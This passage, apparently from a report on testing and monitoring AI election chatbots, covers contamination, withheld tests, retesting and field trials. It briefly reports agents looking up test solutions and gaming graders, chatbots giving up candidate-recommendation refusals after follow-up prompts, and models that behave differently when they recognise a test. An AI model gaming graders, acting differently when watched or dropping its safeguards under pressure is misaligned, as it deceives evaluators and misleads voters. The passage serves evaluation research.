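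Two voters who use the same chatbot on the same day can get different answers too. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) added phrases such as "I am a Democrat" to election questions and found that the phrases affected every model's answers to some degree. Results also varied by language in Gardner's figures, where 32% of questions about voting got a refusal, an error message or no answer in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

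Follow-up questions can undo a safeguard that works at first. NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York races, and all five declined. After two or three prompts, often including a claim to be in a hurry, four of them produced lists. A test limited to the first prompt would have recorded five refusals.

OpenAI replied that this kind of prompting doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Usage data support this. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations, or roughly one in 50 of those about elections. The rarity of such prompts is a good reason not to let them dominate an average score, but it is a weaker excuse for breaking a rule against recommending candidates, because the rule exists for the people who ask, including those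 who ask more than once.

Other tests in 2026 gave very different error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. These figures don't contradict the 13.9%, because the studies asked different questions and counted different faults.

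Tests also differ from real use in how the questions are worded. Gardner's researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and kept the exact phrasing. Those are real searches, but a person talking to a chatbot may write three sentences about a recent move and an expired driving licence. For the voting assistant, last year's enquiries would be closer to real use if the laboratory sends them through the public website and includes some of the follow-up questions.

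### Published tests and withheld ones

If a laboratory publishes its test questions, anyone can repeat the test and challenge the answer key, but suppliers can also train their models on the questions. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose an assistant gets 85% of new questions right, but 40% of the test questions have leaked into its training data, and it gets all of those right. Its score is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 85%, or 91%, so it passes a 90% threshold that it would fail if all the questions were new.

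A laboratory could detect this by asking the assistant 500 old questions and 500 new ones of equal difficulty. The assistant would score six points lower on the new ones, with a margin of error of about four points on the difference.

Contamination would be harmless for part of the assistant's job. If the test covers every registration deadline in the state, a supplier that trains on it teaches the assistant every deadline, which is what the office wants. Contamination is a problem when the questions are a sample from a much larger set, such as all the combinations of age, address history and identification that voters might have. So a standard could publish the full list of fixed facts and withhold only the questions about individual circumstances.

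Leaks take several forms. The near-duplicate pages in the collection of scanned documents are one example. AI agents can also find answers during the test itself. NIST searched the records of its own agent tests and found models looking up published solutions to security puzzles and newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. It calls this "solution contamination", and it calls exploiting a flaw in the marking program "grader gaming". An AI tool found possible cases, and NIST had people confirm each successful case it reported. The records came from tests run for other purposes, with different models and numbers of attempts, so they show that this cheating happens but don't give a reliable estimate of how common it is.

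The voting assistant is supposed to search the web, so a laboratory couldn't forbid searches during a test. It would have to keep the answer key offline.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, tests models on withheld data. NIST invites data providers to submit an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on the data. For each model, it plans to publish the name, dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty. The programme started with results from a single model and three image-analysis tests, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST intends to expand it to hundreds of tasks (NIST, 2026).

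If NIST accepted a task of that kind, the election office could offer its unpublished questions and learn how leading models handle them without running the test itself. But the models would be tested without the documents and instructions that turn one of them into the voting assistant. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, and state that a result is not an endorsement. NIST hopes that it will be possible to generalise to some extent once the programme has many datasets.

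Secrecy also makes mistakes in the test harder to find. Outsiders found many of the faulty questions in physics and programming benchmarks because they could read them. When a test is withheld, only the people who hold the data can check it for errors, and they may have little reason to. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), points out that developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers disclose different things because they have different interests.

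A standard could reduce the conflict by requiring the laboratory to publish the marking guide, the sampling rules and some example questions, and to let an independent reviewer inspect the rest. It could also require the laboratory to retire a third of the questions after each round and publish them.

A standard would also need to limit attempts. Suppose a supplier submits the same assistant 20 times, each time against a fresh sample of 1,000 withheld questions, and advertises only the best score. If the assistant's true accuracy is 90%, its best score will average about 91.8%. The laboratory can prevent this selective reporting by publishing every result.

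### Models that recognise a test

Withholding test questions doesn't stop a model from noticing that it is being tested, and some models show signs of noticing. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) replayed a cybersecurity test in which a model had attacked a real software project. Newer models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a situation they believed was real.

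Recognising a test matters less for plain facts, because an assistant that doesn't know a deadline can't produce it by realising it is being tested. It could still try harder, for instance by searching the web more often. Conduct is a bigger concern. An assistant might refuse to recommend a candidate when the prompt looks like an exam question but recommend one when it looks like a message from a tired voter.

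The laboratory could mix its questions with ordinary traffic on the website so that they are harder to identify as a test. It could also send the same questions in two forms, one that is obviously a test and one that looks like ordinary use. If the assistant breaks its rules more often in the second form, the laboratory should use that result.

### How long a result lasts

Cen and colleagues show that a system's answers can change within a few months. From July to November 2024, they put more than 12,000 versions of 573 election questions to 12 models almost every day. The answers drifted gradually and sometimes shifted suddenly. Some of the shifts matched updates that the developers had announced, while others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across questions. All the models are now old, but developers can still alter a product without telling its users.

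Their design would be useful in a standard because it helps separate changes in the system from changes in the world. The correct answers to some of their questions should have stayed the same throughout the campaign, while others depended on events. If the system's answers to the first kind change, the system has probably changed. The laboratory could keep asking the voting assistant both when the previous election took place and when the next one will be.

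The mix of questions changes too. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's website in a sampled week before the midterms were specifically about elections or voting. On election day, the share was more than 5%. People were also much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A test based on September's questions could therefore include too few about these contests, for which good sources may also be scarcer.

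Hugging Face's *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025) recommends that NIST distinguish one-off tests from continuous evaluation and that organisations set rules for when to test again. Retesting at a fixed interval, such as every year, would be simple but badly suited to the voting assistant. A certificate issued in January could remain valid after the law changed in June, and one issued in October could expire before a special election even though nothing had changed.

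Tying the result to events would make more sense. The certificate could name the election it covers and expire after polling day. It would lapse early if the supplier changed the model, the instructions or the search tool, or if the law changed. After a change in the law, the laboratory would have to update the answer key before the retest, or it would mark newly correct answers as wrong.

If a full retest takes three weeks to mark and the supplier releases a small update every two weeks, the certificate always describes an old version. The laboratory could instead start with 200 questions that the assistant has always answered correctly, and run the full test only if it gets one wrong. If an update breaks 2% of such answers, the chance that at least one of the 200 fails is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The laboratory should keep these questions secret from the supplier, which could otherwise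 make sure that every update got them right.

### What evidence from use looks like

Even a current test of the right product measures the product's answers, not what happens to the people who rely on them. The clearest example is in medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by radiologists using AI or, as usual, by two radiologists without it.

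Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not produce more false alarms. To calculate those percentages, the researchers had to wait and count the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, because the scans alone were not enough. Such cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but they are rare, and even in a trial of this size the difference was not statistically significant.

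The trial tested a system that reads images, so it isn't evidence about chatbots. It also tested radiologists working with the system, which is how hospitals would use it. A benchmark of stored scans could show that the system spots tumours, but not whether radiologists would act on its warnings or become careless.

Few uses of generative models have comparable evidence, partly because it is hard to collect. Breast screening is one well-defined task, and health services already record who later develops cancer. A general chatbot does many tasks, such as drafting letters and explaining tax rules, and nobody routinely records the outcomes. Researchers also can't easily keep a control group from using chatbots that anyone can open on a phone. If a trial took several years, developers would probably replace the model before it finished.

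Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* provides the closest evidence on voting. It describes a preregistered experiment (one whose plan the researchers fixed in advance) with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Participants with an AI voter guide rated it accurate and unbiased. Compared with participants who used their preferred source, they reported a greater intention to vote and chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences.

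That is more than a benchmark could show, but it doesn't establish that the guide was accurate or that more people voted. People given a wrong deadline may rate the guide highly until they learn of the mistake at the polling station. NIST's ARIA pilot also relied partly on user questionnaires.

The experiment's comparison group is one of its merits, because a voter who doesn't use the assistant will look elsewhere, perhaps on a page that is just as out of date. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites another experiment, in which older chatbots improved people's political knowledge about as much as Google Search did. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories roughly three-quarters of the time, and a researcher interviewed for it argued for comparing them with existing search tools.

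An election office could run a better trial than most users of generative AI could. It could show the assistant to a random half of its website's visitors and the existing search page to the rest, then compare how many in each group finish registering before the deadline. If the assistant cuts the share who miss the deadline from 2% to 1%, the trial needs about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.8% takes about 35,000 in each group. Before the trial, the office would have to be confident that the assistant wasn't much worse than the search page, which is one reason to test it in a laboratory first.

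### A limit before release or monitoring afterwards

Supporters of limits before release can point out that an election happens once, so monitoring can't help voters who have already acted on a wrong deadline. A limit also gives the supplier a reason to fix the product before anyone uses it.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that the limit applies to a version that may soon disappear, and to questions that voters may not ask. European law already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but the methods are immature. In three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) found repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident tracking. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, a legal commentary on NIST's findings, concludes that monitoring does not yet have validated methods or agreed metrics.

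In the earlier example, staff who checked 200 conversations a week needed six weeks on average to notice that an update had raised the assistant's error rate from 5% to 7%. Suppose the laboratory had first asked the new version 1,000 questions and rejected it if it got more than 63 wrong. That rule would reject a version with a 7% error rate about 80% of the time, and pass one with the normal 5% rate about 97% of the time.

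The advantage disappears if the test leaves out whatever the update broke. For example, if the extra errors occur only in answers to follow-up questions and the laboratory asks none, the new version passes as easily as the old one. Monitoring might still catch the errors.

The choice therefore depends largely on how many of the serious errors made in use a test before release would have caught. For each serious error that monitoring finds, suppliers could check whether the version responsible had failed similar questions in the test. If most of the errors had appeared in the test, a stricter limit would have protected voters. If few had, the office would do better to spend its money checking more conversations.

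It would also help to compare test scores with error rates in use across many assistants, with people marking a random sample of real conversations by the same rules as the test. If assistants with 5% errors in the test had between 4% and 6% in use, a limit on test errors would be a good safeguard. If the range in use were 2% to 20%, passing the test would mean little. The comparison would need many assistants, because even with 20, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 0.92.

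The choice between a limit before release and monitoring in use also depends on how quickly errors cause harm and whether anyone can reverse it. For the voting assistant, both favour a limit before release, with monitoring to catch what the test missed. A tool that drafts replies for election staff could rely more on monitoring, because someone reads each draft before it goes out. But suppliers can't pool their monitoring figures while each defines an error in use differently, so a standard for monitoring would first have to define such errors.
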